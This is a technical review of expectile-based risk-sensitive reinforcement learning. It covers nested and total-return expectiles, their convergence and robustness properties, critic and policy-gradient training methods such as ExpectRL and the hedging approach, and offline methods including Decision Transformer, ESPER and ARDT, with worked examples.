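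The resulting policy needs only the current state, because two episodes that reach the same state have the same possible futures, and past rewards no longer affect the choice of action. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) proves this for a broad class of risk measures, under continuity and boundedness conditions on the task. But the state must contain everything relevant to the future. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (Marzban, Delage and Li, 2021), which uses a nested expectile to price and hedge options, assumes an extra summary of the past where market prices alone are not enough.

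For the total return, past rewards usually do matter. Suppose a robot's first delivery pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. The robot then chooses between a sure 4 and a second gamble on 10 or 0, again with equal probability. At level 1/4, the four possible plans have these expectiles:

| Choice after earning 10 | Choice after earning 0 | Expectile of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | Sure 4 | 6.5 |
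| Gamble | Gamble | 6.67 |
| Gamble | Sure 4 | 6.75 |
| Sure 4 | Gamble | 6.33 |

The best plan is to gamble only after earning 10. The total will then exceed 6.75 whatever happens, so every outcome has the same weight and the gamble is better because its mean is higher. After earning 0, a second 0 would leave the robot far below 6.75, where losses count three times as much.

The nested version always takes the sure 4, because the gamble alone has an expectile of 2.5. The example also shows why Delage warns that applying a risk measure to the total reward can violate dynamic consistency. A robot that earned 10 and then recalculated, applying level 1/4 to only the remaining rewards, would drop its plan to gamble and take the sure 4.

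Other risk measures have the same difficulty. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces it to the tower property, which most risk measures lack. The mean has this property because the average of conditional averages is the overall average. Luo and Delage cite a result that only the mean, minimum and maximum of the total return (expectile levels 1/2, 0 and 1) generally have optimal policies that ignore history.

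Adding the running total of costs to the state fixes this. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, show how to do so for measures that are the minimum of an expected score over some parameter, such as CVaR. Each step contributes the change its cost makes to the score. These changes add up to the score of the whole episode, so the task becomes an ordinary expected-cost problem. The optimal policy then depends on history only through the running total. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that with discounting, the state also needs the current discount factor.

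The balance condition allows a similar method for the expectile, which is not among Chávez and Li's examples. The method takes a candidate value m and scores each episode by its return minus m, multiplying negative scores by the odds multiplier. Some policy has an expectile of at least m exactly when the best average score is at least zero, so one can search for the m at which the best average score is zero. This requires a larger state and a search over m in addition to the usual search over policies.

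### Convergence at every level

Clavier and colleagues prove that the nested expectile's Bellman update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of value estimates closer together. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same values from any starting point.

Suppose two sets of estimates differ by at most d in every state, so the first is never higher than the second plus d. Since the expectile never falls when values rise, the expectile of the first set is at most that of the second plus d. The same holds with the sets swapped, so after discounting, the updated estimates differ by at most γd. Choosing the best action in each state does not widen this gap, so the argument also covers the search for an optimal policy.

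The contraction also holds above level 1/2, at least when rewards are bounded, although Clavier and colleagues say it fails there. Their proof uses only monotonicity (higher values never lower the expectile) and translation invariance (adding a constant to every value adds it to the expectile), and expectiles have both properties at every level between 0 and 1. For example, if two next states are equally likely and worth 0 and 10, the expectile at level 0.9 is 9. Raising the better state's value by 1 raises the expectile by 0.9, and raising both values by 1 raises it by 1, which is the most it can move when neither value changes by more than 1.

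Bäuerle and Glauner reach the same conclusion in general terms. They need coherence to handle unbounded costs, but when costs are bounded, the contraction holds without it. Luo and Delage prove a contraction for learning from samples, again at every level between 0 and 1. In their bound, each update multiplies the error by at best 1 − (1 − γ) × min(α, 1 − α). With γ = 0.99, this is 0.995 at level 1/2 and 0.999 at both 0.1 and 0.9. Extreme levels may slow learning, but optimistic levels are no worse than equally extreme pessimistic ones.

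At levels above 1/2, the expectile is the highest mean over a set of models instead of the lowest, so maximising it means planning for good luck. In the ten-step example, level 0.9 gives a nested value of about 9.9, which is the mean return when the odds of success at every step are nine times their true value.

### The nested expectile as a robust value

Clavier and colleagues also prove that, at levels up to 1/2, a policy's nested expectile equals its lowest expected return over a set of models of the environment, and the best nested value equals the best worst-case return over that set. The set contains every model whose next-state probabilities, for each state and action, stay within the density-ratio limit around the nominal model, in which the policy trains.

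The proof replaces the expectile in the Bellman equation with the lowest mean over the set:

value of an action = reward now + γ × lowest average value of the next state

The limit applies to each state and action separately, a condition called rectangularity, so the worst next-state distributions for every state and action can be combined into one model that still belongs to the set. The policy's ordinary value under that model satisfies the equation above, which has only one solution by the contraction property. Under any other model in the set, the average at each step is at least as high, so the policy's value cannot be lower. Clavier and colleagues give a shorter argument by applying a general theorem on risk-sensitive decision processes.

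Bäuerle and Glauner had already proved the equivalence for coherent risk measures in general. They describe it as a game in which the controller commits to a policy and nature picks the most harmful distribution of disturbances in each situation. This partly answers Delage's complaint that nested measures are hard to interpret. The 5 in the ten-step example is hard to relate to the distribution of returns, but it equals the mean return if each step succeeds half the time.

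The equivalence also helps in choosing between the two versions. Suppose the robot crosses the bridge ten times in an episode, starting again after any slide, and the engineers know only that slides happen in 5 to 30 per cent of crossings. The expected return at 30 per cent is 10, and so is the nested expectile at level 0.21, the level that matches this range. The expectile of the total return at the same level is 53, because its hostile model is limited to one factor of 3.9 spread over all ten crossings. The nested version is therefore right for doubt about transition probabilities. If the engineers trust their estimate of 10 per cent and just dislike low total returns, the expectile of the total is closer to what they want.

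If a policy picks its actions at random, a separate decision is whether to take the expectile over those actions too. Luo and Delage average over the actions and apply the expectile only to the reward and the next state. If the expectile also covers the actions, exploration counts as a risk, and a cautious learner may stop exploring.

### Transitions the nominal model never produces

The theorem covers only models that reweight transitions the nominal model already produces. A deterministic simulator has only one next state for each state and action, so the theorem's set of models contains only the simulator at every expectile level.

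This matters for the experiments of Clavier and colleagues, who use MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard tasks compute each next state without random noise. In one test they vary the torso mass of a four-legged walker from 0.1 to 3.0, where the nominal value is 0.33. A heavier torso moves differently, so the same action from the same state leads to a next state that the nominal simulator would not produce. When training uses only the nominal simulator, the theorem does not cover that change, and any robustness to it must have another cause.

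Adding noise to the simulator only partly helps. If the noise is normally distributed and a heavier torso shifts its centre, the ratio of the two densities has no upper limit, so the shifted model is outside the set at every level above 0. The nested value can still be a valid lower bound on the policy's expected return. If next-state values are normally distributed, the expectile at level 0.1 is 0.86 standard deviations below their mean. A change that lowers the average next-state value by no more than this, in every state and for every action the policy takes, cannot take the policy's expected return below its nested value. Whether a given change of mass is that small depends on how much noise the designer added.

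Another way to cover new transitions is to treat the reference distribution as uncertain. *An extreme worst-case risk measure by expectile* (2024) studies the worst expectile over a Wasserstein ball, the set of all distributions within a certain distance of a reference. The distance measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, so the ball includes distributions with outcomes that the reference never produces. If a simulator always leads to a state worth 7, a ball of radius 1 also includes the distribution in which a state worth 6 is certain. The designer has to choose a radius as well as a level. The calculation reduces to a convex optimisation problem, which a critic would face at every update. There is no general formula for the answer, and the paper looks for approximations at extreme levels.

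### What varies in the critic's target

Clavier and colleagues found that the expectile level changed the results even when the simulator was deterministic, so the critic's target must vary for some other reason.

The critic's targets can vary for several reasons. The network that supplies the next state's value keeps changing during training, so the same recorded transition has different targets at different times. TD3, the algorithm the paper modifies, normally adds noise to the next action when it computes a target. The critic is a network with limited precision, so similar states and actions share an estimate even when their targets differ. And if the state omits something relevant, such as the time left in the episode, identical states can have different targets.

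A low level makes the critic weight the lower targets more heavily in all these cases. This can be useful because critics tend to overestimate values when the policy selects the actions with the highest estimates. Correcting that was one of the aims of Clavier and colleagues. A low level might also produce some robustness by accident. Where values drop sharply between neighbouring states, a pessimistic critic gives the whole neighbourhood a low value, and the policy may learn to avoid it. But this is caution about the critic's errors, which the density-ratio theorem does not describe.

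### What domain randomisation changes

Domain randomisation means training across environments whose physical parameters are drawn at random, for instance with a new torso mass in each episode. Clavier and colleagues combine it with the expectile and write the objective as

average over environments of (nested expectile within each environment)

Taken literally, this objective cannot have its intended effect in a deterministic simulator. Once the mass is fixed, nothing within the environment is random, so the nested expectile is just the ordinary return, and the objective is the average return over environments at every expectile level.

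Their critic, however, takes the state and action as inputs but not the mass, and it trains on a mix of transitions from all the environments. The same state and action can therefore lead to different next states, depending on the mass. The expectile loss applies to that mixture, so the critic becomes pessimistic about the mass, which is probably what a designer would want.

The value the critic learns can be far from the written objective. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, nine in ten environments give a reward of 1 at every step, the rest give 0, and the state does not reveal which environment it is. The written objective is 9 at every expectile level. A critic that does not take the environment parameter as input is trained on targets that differ by 1 at each step, and at level 0.1 it learns a value of 5.

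Here 5 is also the expectile of the ten environments' returns, but only because the same environment is the bad one at every step. Suppose instead that there are two equally likely environments, where one gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the other gives 0 and then 1. The return is 1 in both, but at level 0.1 the critic values each step at 0.1 and the episode at 0.2. It has in effect learned the value for an environment whose parameters can change from one step to the next, always for the worse. That value suits a robot whose load may shift during the episode, but it is too pessimistic for a robot whose mass is unknown and constant.

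A designer who wants to optimize the objective as written can give the critic the parameters as an extra input during training, and the policy still doesn't need them. In a deterministic simulator, though, the expectile level again has no effect.

To be cautious about constant parameters, one can estimate the policy's expected return in each environment and take a single expectile over those estimates. As the level falls, this expectile approaches the lowest expected return of any environment. Clavier and colleagues use this minimum to test worst-case performance. They average the returns of 30 episodes in each environment of a grid and report the lowest average. But a single expectile over environments has no step-by-step recursion of the usual kind, so the learner needs returns from whole episodes, and enough of them in each environment to average out random variation.

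## Training a policy online with an expectile

A program that learns online has to estimate the expectile from its own experience and use the estimate to improve the policy. The nested expectile is defined recursively, so a critic can estimate it one step at a time. The expectile of the total return has no such recursion, so training on it requires whole episodes.

### The critic update

After taking action a in state s, the learner observes a reward r and a next state s′. It compares its current estimate Q(s, a) with the target r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the average of Q(s′, a′) over the actions the policy might take next. The difference is the error:

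δ = r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)

Ordinary training adds a small fraction ζ of δ to the estimate. Luo and Delage make the fraction depend on the sign of δ:

- if δ is positive, add 2ζαδ
- if δ is negative, add 2ζ(1 − α)δ

At level 1/2 both rules add ζδ, which is the ordinary update. In the bridge example, suppose the estimate starts at 7, ζ is 0.1, and the robot crosses safely twice and then slides into the river.

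| Crossing | Target | δ at level 0.5 | New estimate | δ at level 0.1 | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 3 | 7.30 | 3 | 7.06 |
| Safe | 10 | 2.70 | 7.57 | 2.94 | 7.12 |
| Slide | −20 | −27.57 | 4.81 | −27.12 | 2.24 |

At level 0.5 the learner multiplies every error by 0.1. At level 0.1 it multiplies positive errors by 0.02 and negative ones by 0.18. With many more crossings and a shrinking learning rate, the estimate settles at 7 for level 0.5 and at −5 for level 0.1. The average return would also be −5 if the robot slid on half of its crossings.

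The second estimate also takes longer to settle. Near −5, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.036, compared with 0.1 at level 0.5, so correcting an error in the estimate takes almost three times as long at the same learning rate. Comparing levels after a fixed number of steps may therefore mean comparing a fully trained critic with a partly trained one.

Luo and Delage prove that, for a fixed policy and finitely many states and actions, the estimates converge to the nested expectile with probability 1. The step sizes must shrink as they do when learning an expectile from independent samples, and the learner must keep revisiting every state and action. Delage gives a matching theorem for Q-learning, where the target uses the best next action instead of the policy's average and the estimates converge to the optimal nested values.

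Neither theorem covers neural networks, where each update also changes the estimates for similar states. Most deep-learning versions compute V(s′) with a target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic, to keep the targets steady.

### An early use in hedging

One of the first deep-learning versions came from finance. The writer of an option sells someone the right to buy a share at a fixed price, then trades the share to offset the possible loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* trains one trading policy for the writer and another for the buyer, each to minimise a nested expectile of its losses. The fair price leaves both sides with the same risk, and equals half the difference between the writer's and the buyer's lowest achievable risks, both calculated with no initial payment.

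The paper illustrates the need for a nested measure with a two-period example, using CVaR and a share that starts at 100. A writer who minimises the CVaR of the final loss appears to need 26.36 in capital. But if the writer recalculates after the first period, they would hold fewer shares than planned in two of the three cases. Allowing for this change of plan, the writer needs 27.94, about 6 per cent more.

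The training method extends DDPG, an algorithm that trains a critic together with a policy network, the actor. The critic learns with the expectile update. The actor then shifts each trade in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate of risk. An exact gradient would contain a second term, because changing the policy also changes the risk of later trades. Marzban and colleagues drop this term, as is common in ordinary reinforcement learning. The usual justification applies only to averages, and they left its extension to risk measures for later work. On a simple option, though, their policies came close to the optimum they calculated by dynamic programming.

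Under a nested expectile, past gains do not affect the next decision, so the state can omit them and each month's gain can serve as an immediate reward. When the researchers instead gave the whole result as one reward at the end, training took longer and the policies were worse, with higher risk for both the writer (1.01 instead of 0.91) and the buyer (−0.41 instead of −0.59).

Knowing when to stop training was harder. The nested expectile can't be estimated from the total losses on held-out price paths alone, because it depends on the distribution of the next value in every state along each path. Marzban and colleagues instead used expectiles of the total loss, at levels equivalent to 0.01 to 0.1 for returns. They chose levels at least as cautious as the training level because a nested expectile is more cautious than a single one at the same level.

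### Overestimation and ExpectRL

ExpectRL, the method of Clavier and colleagues, is meant to correct critics' overestimation of values as well as to make policies more robust.

Overestimation arises because a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose error is positive. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. The critic uses this inflated value in the target for the previous state. If new errors of this size arise at every step and γ is 0.99, the bias builds up to about 50.

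Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that overestimation also occurs when an actor follows the critic's gradient rather than picking the maximum directly. They trained DDPG on two simulated locomotion tasks and found that the critic's estimates were clearly higher than the actual returns from 1,000 episodes. The error can also reinforce itself, since a critic that overrates a bad action leads the actor to choose it more often.

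Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target:

target = r + γ × min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

In the two-action example, suppose the policy chooses by the first critic and the second has independent errors of the same size. The target's average error then goes from 0.5 to −0.25, so the correction overshoots. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this risk because a policy avoids actions that look bad, which keeps underestimates from spreading the way overestimates do. *Mitigating Estimation Errors by Twin TD-Regularized Actor and Critic* (2023) treats the underestimation as a problem, and reports that it usually occurs early in learning or when the rewards or states are inaccurate.

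The designer can't directly control the size of TD3's correction, which depends on how much the two critics disagree. ExpectRL uses one critic and lets the designer set the correction through the expectile level. In the two-action example, level 1/4 would remove the bias exactly, because the chosen action's error is 1 three times as often as it is −1, and this level triples the odds of the lower outcome. Nobody knows these odds in a real task, so the level still needs tuning.

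Training with ExpectRL repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts, with some random noise for exploration, and the program stores the transition in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience.
2. The program draws a batch of 100 stored transitions and computes the target r + γQ′(s′, π(s′)) for each, where Q′ is the target network and π(s′) is the policy's action in the next state.
3. The critic takes a gradient step on the expectile loss at level α.
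4. After every second critic step, as is usual in TD3, the actor takes a gradient step towards actions with higher critic values, and the target networks move slightly towards the current ones.

Only the third step differs from TD3 with a single critic, and at level 1/2 the two algorithms are identical. In the version with domain randomisation, the transitions come from many environments.

Setting the level to 1/2 in ExpectRL removes TD3's protection against overestimation, so it is not a neutral baseline. If a lower level gives better results, the policy may have become more cautious about the environment, or the critic may just have become more accurate. An experiment can separate these two explanations by measuring the critic's bias directly, as Fujimoto and colleagues did.

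### The sign of the error

It is easy to reverse the sign by mistake when implementing ExpectRL, because the weight in the expectile loss depends on the sign of the error. Clavier and colleagues define the expectile using the outcome minus the estimate as the error. For a critic, that is the target minus the estimate, and a level below 1/2 gives a pessimistic value. But their printed training loss, equation 11, uses the estimate minus the target. This swaps the two weights, so a critic with its level set to 0.1 learns the 0.9-expectile. In the bridge example, it would learn a value of 9.6 instead of −5.

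With squared error, the order of subtraction makes no difference, which is probably why the mistake went unnoticed. The loss is printed in the same order in the paper's introduction and appendix. The experiments probably used the correct order, because the reversed one would have made the critic optimistic and worsened the overestimation, whereas lower levels generally improved on the single-critic baseline.

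The hedging paper has a similar mistake. It works with costs and describes levels near 1 as the worst case, but with its printed weights those levels give the best case. Delage's later slides give the correct weights. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* defines the error as target minus estimate and uses levels above 1/2 to make the critic optimistic. Its code would be correct for that purpose, but a designer who wants caution has to change the level before reusing it.

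A test with two outcomes catches all of these mistakes. Give the critic one state and one action, end the episode after one step, and make the reward 0 or 10 equally often. At level 0.1 the odds of the 0 are nine times their true value, so the correct answer is 1:

```python
level = 0.1
q = 5.0
for step in range(2000):
    for target in (0.0, 10.0):
        u = target - q                 # the order that matters
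        weight = level if u > 0 else 1 - level
        q += 0.01 * weight * (target - q)
print(q)                               # about 1
```

Changing the marked line to `q - target` gives about 9. A result of 5 means the level has no effect. The test is most useful when it runs through the actual training code, including any conversion between rewards and costs, because another part of the program can change the sign even if the loss function is correct. The test is uninformative at level 0.5, because both orders give 5.

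### Policy gradients and altered transition probabilities

The actor updates in DDPG and TD3 need continuous actions, such as the force on a joint. For a choice between separate actions, such as the road and the bridge, the policy can instead give each action a probability, which training adjusts. Luo and Delage developed an actor-critic method for such policies.

The exact gradient is hard to compute for a nested expectile. The value of the first state is the average of its action values:

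V(s₀) = Σ π(a|s₀) Q(s₀, a)

Here π(a|s₀) is the probability of action a in state s₀. When the policy's parameters θ change, V(s₀) changes partly because the action probabilities do, and partly because the policy will act differently later, which changes Q. In ordinary reinforcement learning, Q is an average over next states, so its gradient is also an average over next states, and the learner can estimate it from real episodes. A lower expectile is an average too, but under the least favourable model in its set. Working through the later states in the same way gives

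∇V(s₀) = E\*[Σ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

where E\* is the average over episodes generated by that least favourable model.

The learner has no episodes from the least favourable model. At level 0.1, the robot slides on half of its crossings in that model but on only a tenth of its real crossings. If it can still choose how to get out of the river after sliding, the exact gradient gives those choices five times the weight they have in real experience.

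Luo and Delage note that finding the altered probabilities usually requires solving a constrained optimisation problem at every step. An expectile makes this easier, because the critic's estimate already separates the outcomes that become more likely from those that become less likely. But correcting a real episode would still require multiplying the factors for all its steps. An episode with ten slides would get a weight of 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, so a few unlucky episodes would dominate the gradient.

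### The surrogate gradient

Luo and Delage avoid the problem by using a different gradient, which they call a surrogate:

θ ← θ + η∇ Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

The learning rate is η, and d(s) is the weight given to state s. The update treats Q as fixed, so it compares the actions in each state using the current critic's values and ignores the effect of the new policy on later values. The weights d(s) can come from any distribution that gives every state positive probability, so there is no need to calculate how often each state would be visited under the least favourable model.

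Their theory uses a softmax policy, which has a separate parameter θ(s, a) for each action in each state and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of that parameter. The update then becomes

θ(s, a) ← θ(s, a) + ηd(s)π(a|s)[Q(s, a) − V(s)]

At the fork between the road and the bridge, level 0.1 gives the road a value of 6 and the bridge a value of −5. If the policy starts by choosing each half the time, V is 0.5, so the road's value is 5.5 above V and the bridge's is 5.5 below. With η = 0.1 and d(s) = 1, one update raises the road's parameter by 0.275 and lowers the bridge's by the same amount. The probability of taking the road rises from 50 to about 63 per cent. At level 1/2, the road's value is 6 and the bridge's is 7, and one update by the same rule raises the probability of taking the bridge from 50 to about 51 per cent.

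With a small enough learning rate, updating the policy with the surrogate does not lower its nested expectile in any state. The new action probabilities give each state an average of the old policy's Q at least as high as before. An expectile never falls when the values of next states rise, so also using the new policy one step later cannot lower any action's value. The same argument applies to every later step.

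The values keep rising but cannot exceed a fixed bound, so they converge. Luo and Delage show that the updates shrink to zero and that no action with a value above the limit can remain, which makes the limit optimal. Most of the proof follows an earlier one for ordinary policy gradients. The main difference is that the surrogate is not the gradient of any single objective of the usual kind, so Luo and Delage needed a new argument for why the updates shrink to zero.

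The theorem makes strong assumptions. It requires finitely many states and actions, a separate parameter for each state-action pair, and exact knowledge of Q before each policy update. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the learning rate can be at most (1 − γ)/5, which is 0.002 when γ is 0.99. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. In a neural network, where states share parameters, an update that improves the policy in one state can make it worse in another. The weights d(s) then matter, and the guarantee no longer applies.

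The practical algorithm updates the critic and the policy together, without waiting for the critic to converge. The gradient sums over all the actions in a state, so it does not depend on which action the robot took. The algorithm can therefore reuse old transitions from a replay buffer. With continuous actions, the algorithm can approximate the sum by sampling several actions.

For a continuous policy that adds normally distributed noise to a preferred action, the surrogate approaches the actor update of DDPG as the noise shrinks to zero. ExpectRL and the hedging method therefore omit the same terms as the surrogate. The softmax theorem gives some reason to think omitting them is reasonable, but it does not prove that either method converges.

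### The policy gradient for the total return

Patel and colleagues optimise the expectile of the total return. In terms of returns instead of their costs, let R be the return of an episode and m its expectile under the current policy. Let w be α when R is above m and 1 − α otherwise, so that the balance condition becomes

E[w(R − m)] = 0

A change in the policy changes the probabilities of the episodes. Let G be the sum of ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) over an episode, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the episode's actions more likely. Differentiating the balance condition gives E[w(R − m)G] − E[w]∇m = 0, and therefore

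∇m = E[w(R − m)G] / E[w]

The update makes actions from episodes with returns above m more likely and actions from episodes with returns below m less likely, with a weight (1 − α)/α times as large for the episodes below m. When α = 1/2, the weights are equal, and the formula is the ordinary policy gradient with the mean return as a baseline.

Suppose a robot chooses the bridge with probability 1/2, and one parameter controls that probability. At level 1/4, the expectile of its return is 4.09. Road episodes, which return 6, and safe crossings are both above this value, while slides are far below it. The formula gives a gradient of −0.87, so the robot should take the bridge less often. The gradient of the mean is 0.25, so a robot trained on the mean should take the bridge more often.

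The formula uses ordinary episodes from the current policy and needs no altered transition probabilities, because w depends only on each episode's final return. Each update has three steps:

1. Run n episodes and record the return Rᵢ and the direction Gᵢ of each.
2. Find the sample expectile m̂ by solving Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − m̂) = 0, for example by bisection.
3. Estimate the gradient as Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − m̂)Gᵢ / Σ wᵢ, and change the policy's parameters a little in that direction.

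The estimate is slightly biased because the same episodes determine both m̂ and the gradient. Patel and colleagues prove that its mean squared error is at most C/n, where n is the number of episodes and C does not depend on n or on the policy's parameters.

The constant C contains a term that grows like 1/α⁶ as the level α approaches 0, so lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 can raise the bound more than a millionfold. The actual error may grow much less, but rare failures still make learning difficult at low levels. If a policy returns 0 in 1 per cent of episodes and 10 in the rest, about 53 per cent of batches of 64 episodes contain no failures. In those batches every return equals m̂, and the estimated gradient is zero.

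With N updates, √N episodes per update and a step size of 1/√N, the expected squared size of the gradient is at most a constant divided by √N. This holds for a policy picked at random from those produced during training, provided N is large enough. If the policy's parameters have limits, the bound covers only the part of the gradient that the algorithm can follow within them. Halving the bound requires four times as many updates and eight times as many episodes in total.

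A small gradient shows only that small changes to the policy no longer help much. Patel and colleagues note that their result does not guarantee even a local optimum, whereas Luo and Delage prove convergence to the best policy under stricter assumptions. The proof also requires returns to be bounded and to have a bounded probability density, so it does not cover examples with only a few possible returns, like the bridge. The gradient formula needs only that the return has zero probability of exactly equalling its expectile.

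As in the example with two deliveries, the policy may also need the running total of rewards in its state. Without that total, it may never reach the best plan, however long it trains.

### Comparison of the methods

All three actor-critic methods use the expectile level in the critic and leave the form of the actor update unchanged. Patel and colleagues' method has no critic, so it uses the level directly in the policy gradient.

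| Method | What it optimises | Data it needs | Where the level enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marzban and colleagues | Nested expectile of hedging losses | Price changes from simulated or historical paths | Critic loss, stated for costs |
| ExpectRL, by Clavier and colleagues | Nested expectile, with some pessimism about the critic's own errors | Stored transitions, with continuous actions | Critic loss |
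| Luo and Delage | Nested expectile over rewards and next states, averaged over the policy's random actions | Stored transitions, with discrete or continuous actions | Critic update |
| Patel and colleagues | Expectile of the total return | New whole episodes for every policy update | Sample expectile and the weight of each episode in the gradient |

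## Training from recorded play against an adversary

A policy that learns offline from recorded play against one adversary may later face a stronger one, so the learner has to estimate how each action would do against replies that the recorded adversary rarely made. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) does this with two expectiles, a lower one over the adversary's replies and an upper one over the policy's own later actions. The method, ARDT, uses these expectiles to relabel the training data for a simpler method called Decision Transformer.

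### Decision Transformer and lucky episodes

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) treat reinforcement learning as a prediction task. They train a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on recorded episodes, without a critic or a Bellman equation. For each step, the network receives the state and the return-to-go (the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode) and learns to predict the recorded action. To use the network, the designer sets a high target return, and the network picks the action that usually accompanied such a return in the recorded episodes. The program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives.

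This works well on standard benchmarks. Across nine locomotion datasets, where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 46.4 for plain imitation of the same data and 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, a strong method with a critic. On most tasks, Decision Transformer did about as well as imitating only the best-scoring part of the data.

Imitating the best episodes makes sense if good returns come from good actions. The benchmark tasks are close to deterministic, so they mostly do. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example where they don't. A player has three options:

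- a gamble that pays 5 or −15 with equal probability
- a gamble that pays 1 or −6 with equal probability
- a sure payment of 1

The recorded player chose at random among two gambles and a sure payoff of 1. With a target return of 5, Decision Transformer always takes the first gamble, because no other option ever paid 5, and it averages −5. With a target of 1, it takes the second gamble a third of the time, because a third of the recorded episodes that paid 1 were lucky wins at that gamble. It then averages −0.17, although it could have taken the sure payoff every time. More data would not help, because the share of lucky wins would stay the same.

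A weak adversary causes the same problem. Suppose a saboteur can ice the bridge whenever they like, but did so on only 10 per cent of the recorded crossings. The other crossings returned 10, while the road always returned 6. With a target return of 10, Decision Transformer takes the bridge every time. If the saboteur now ices it every time, each crossing returns −20.

### ESPER and expected returns

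ESPER, the method Paster, McIlraith and Ba propose, replaces each recorded return with an average over episodes in which the policy behaved similarly. One network sorts the episodes into groups. A second network tries to predict the next state, and the first is penalised if knowing the group makes this prediction easier. This prevents the groups from separating lucky episodes from unlucky ones. The groups must also help predict the policy's actions, since otherwise the first network could put every episode in one group. ESPER then trains a Decision Transformer on the episodes, each labelled with its group's average return.

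In the gambling example, each ideal group would contain one action, and the groups' average returns would be −5, −2.5 and 1. A target of 1 would then lead to the sure payment. In the experiments, ESPER scored 1.0 on this task and Decision Transformer scored −0.02.

Paster and colleagues also used Connect Four, a board game in which players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. The opponent had a 20 per cent chance of being unable to play in the rightmost column, and part of the data came from a policy that always played there. This policy is easy to block, but it sometimes won because the opponent failed to do so. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, ESPER averaged 0.99. Decision Transformer averaged 0.8 according to the results table, but its best average was 0.2 according to the text.

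That test used the same opponent as the recorded data. If the opponent changes, ESPER's averages are out of date. In the sabotage example, the recorded returns average 7 for the bridge and 6 for the road, so ESPER also takes the bridge.

Tang and colleagues prove that, in a game whose outcome depends only on the players' moves, this kind of training reaches its target return if the new adversary behaves as the recorded one did in episodes with the target label. For Decision Transformer, these are the episodes in which the adversary happened to play badly, while for ESPER they reflect the recorded adversary's usual play. Neither method is therefore guaranteed to reach its target against a better adversary.

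### How ARDT relabels the data

ARDT labels each recorded action with an estimate of its worst-case return. This is the return if the adversary, which sees the action first, replies as harmfully as possible and the policy plays as well as possible afterwards.

ARDT uses two value networks. L(s, a) estimates the value of action a before the adversary replies, and Q(s, a, b) estimates its value after reply b. Training has six steps:

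1. Train both networks on the recorded returns-to-go, so that they start near the average returns.
2. Move Q(s, a, b) towards r + L(s′, a′), where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's next recorded action. Use the expectile loss at level 1 − α, which favours the policy's better next actions.
3. Move L(s, a) towards Q(s, a, b) over the recorded replies b. Use the expectile loss at level α, which favours the replies that hurt the policy most.
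4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, so that information about the end of the game reaches earlier and earlier moves.
5. Replace the return-to-go at every recorded step with L(s, a).
6. Train an ordinary Decision Transformer on the relabelled data, and give it a high target return when it plays.

As α approaches 0 in a deterministic game, the labels approach

L(s, a) = min over recorded b of [r + max over recorded a′ of L(s′, a′)]

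This is the usual rule for solving a two-player game backwards from the end, but it covers only recorded moves. If the saboteur never iced the bridge in the recorded play, the bridge's label is 10 at every expectile level.

The loss printed by Tang and colleagues subtracts the target from the estimate, as ExpectRL's does. But they also reverse the condition that chooses the weight, so a low α correctly gives a pessimistic estimate.

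### A game worked by hand

Suppose a robot goes north or south. A rival then blocks the way or stays clear, and the episode ends after the robot takes one of two paths. In the recorded play, both players chose each option with equal probability.

| First move | Rival's reply | Returns from the two turnings |
|---|---|---|
| North | Stays clear | 12 or 8 |
| North | Blocks | 2 or 0 |
| South | Stays clear | 10 or 0 |
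| South | Blocks | 6 or 0 |

For two equally likely values, the expectile at level α is α times the higher value plus 1 − α times the lower one.

At α = 0.5, both expectiles are averages. If the robot goes north, its two turnings average 10 when the rival stays clear and 1 when it blocks, so north gets a label of 5.5. For south, the averages are 5 and 3 and the label is 4, so the robot goes north.

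At α = 0.01, the upper expectile has level 0.99 and is close to the value of the better turning. For north, it is 11.96 if the rival stays clear and 1.98 if it blocks. The lower expectile of these two values gives north a label of 0.01 × 11.96 + 0.99 × 1.98 = 2.08. For south, the two values are 9.9 and 5.94, and the label is 5.98. These labels are close to the exact worst-case returns of 2 for north and 6 for south. The robot now goes south, where it can get at least 6 whatever the rival does. Its choice switches from north to south when α falls below about 0.37.

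α changes how well the robot is assumed to play as well as how cautious it is about the rival, so caution alone does not explain the whole change. At α = 0.5, the labels average over random replies by the rival and random turnings by the robot. Against this random rival, a robot that always takes the better turning would average (12 + 2)/2 = 7 by going north and (10 + 6)/2 = 8 by going south, so south is the best response even to the average recorded adversary. North gets the higher label at 0.5 only because the recorded robot often took a bad turning after going south.

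In games with more than one move, ARDT at level 1/2 is not quite equivalent to methods based on expected returns, such as ESPER, although Tang and colleagues describe it that way. ESPER can put the episodes in which the robot went south and then took the better turning in a separate group, whose average is 8. The matching group for north has an average of 7, so ESPER with ideal groups would send the robot south.

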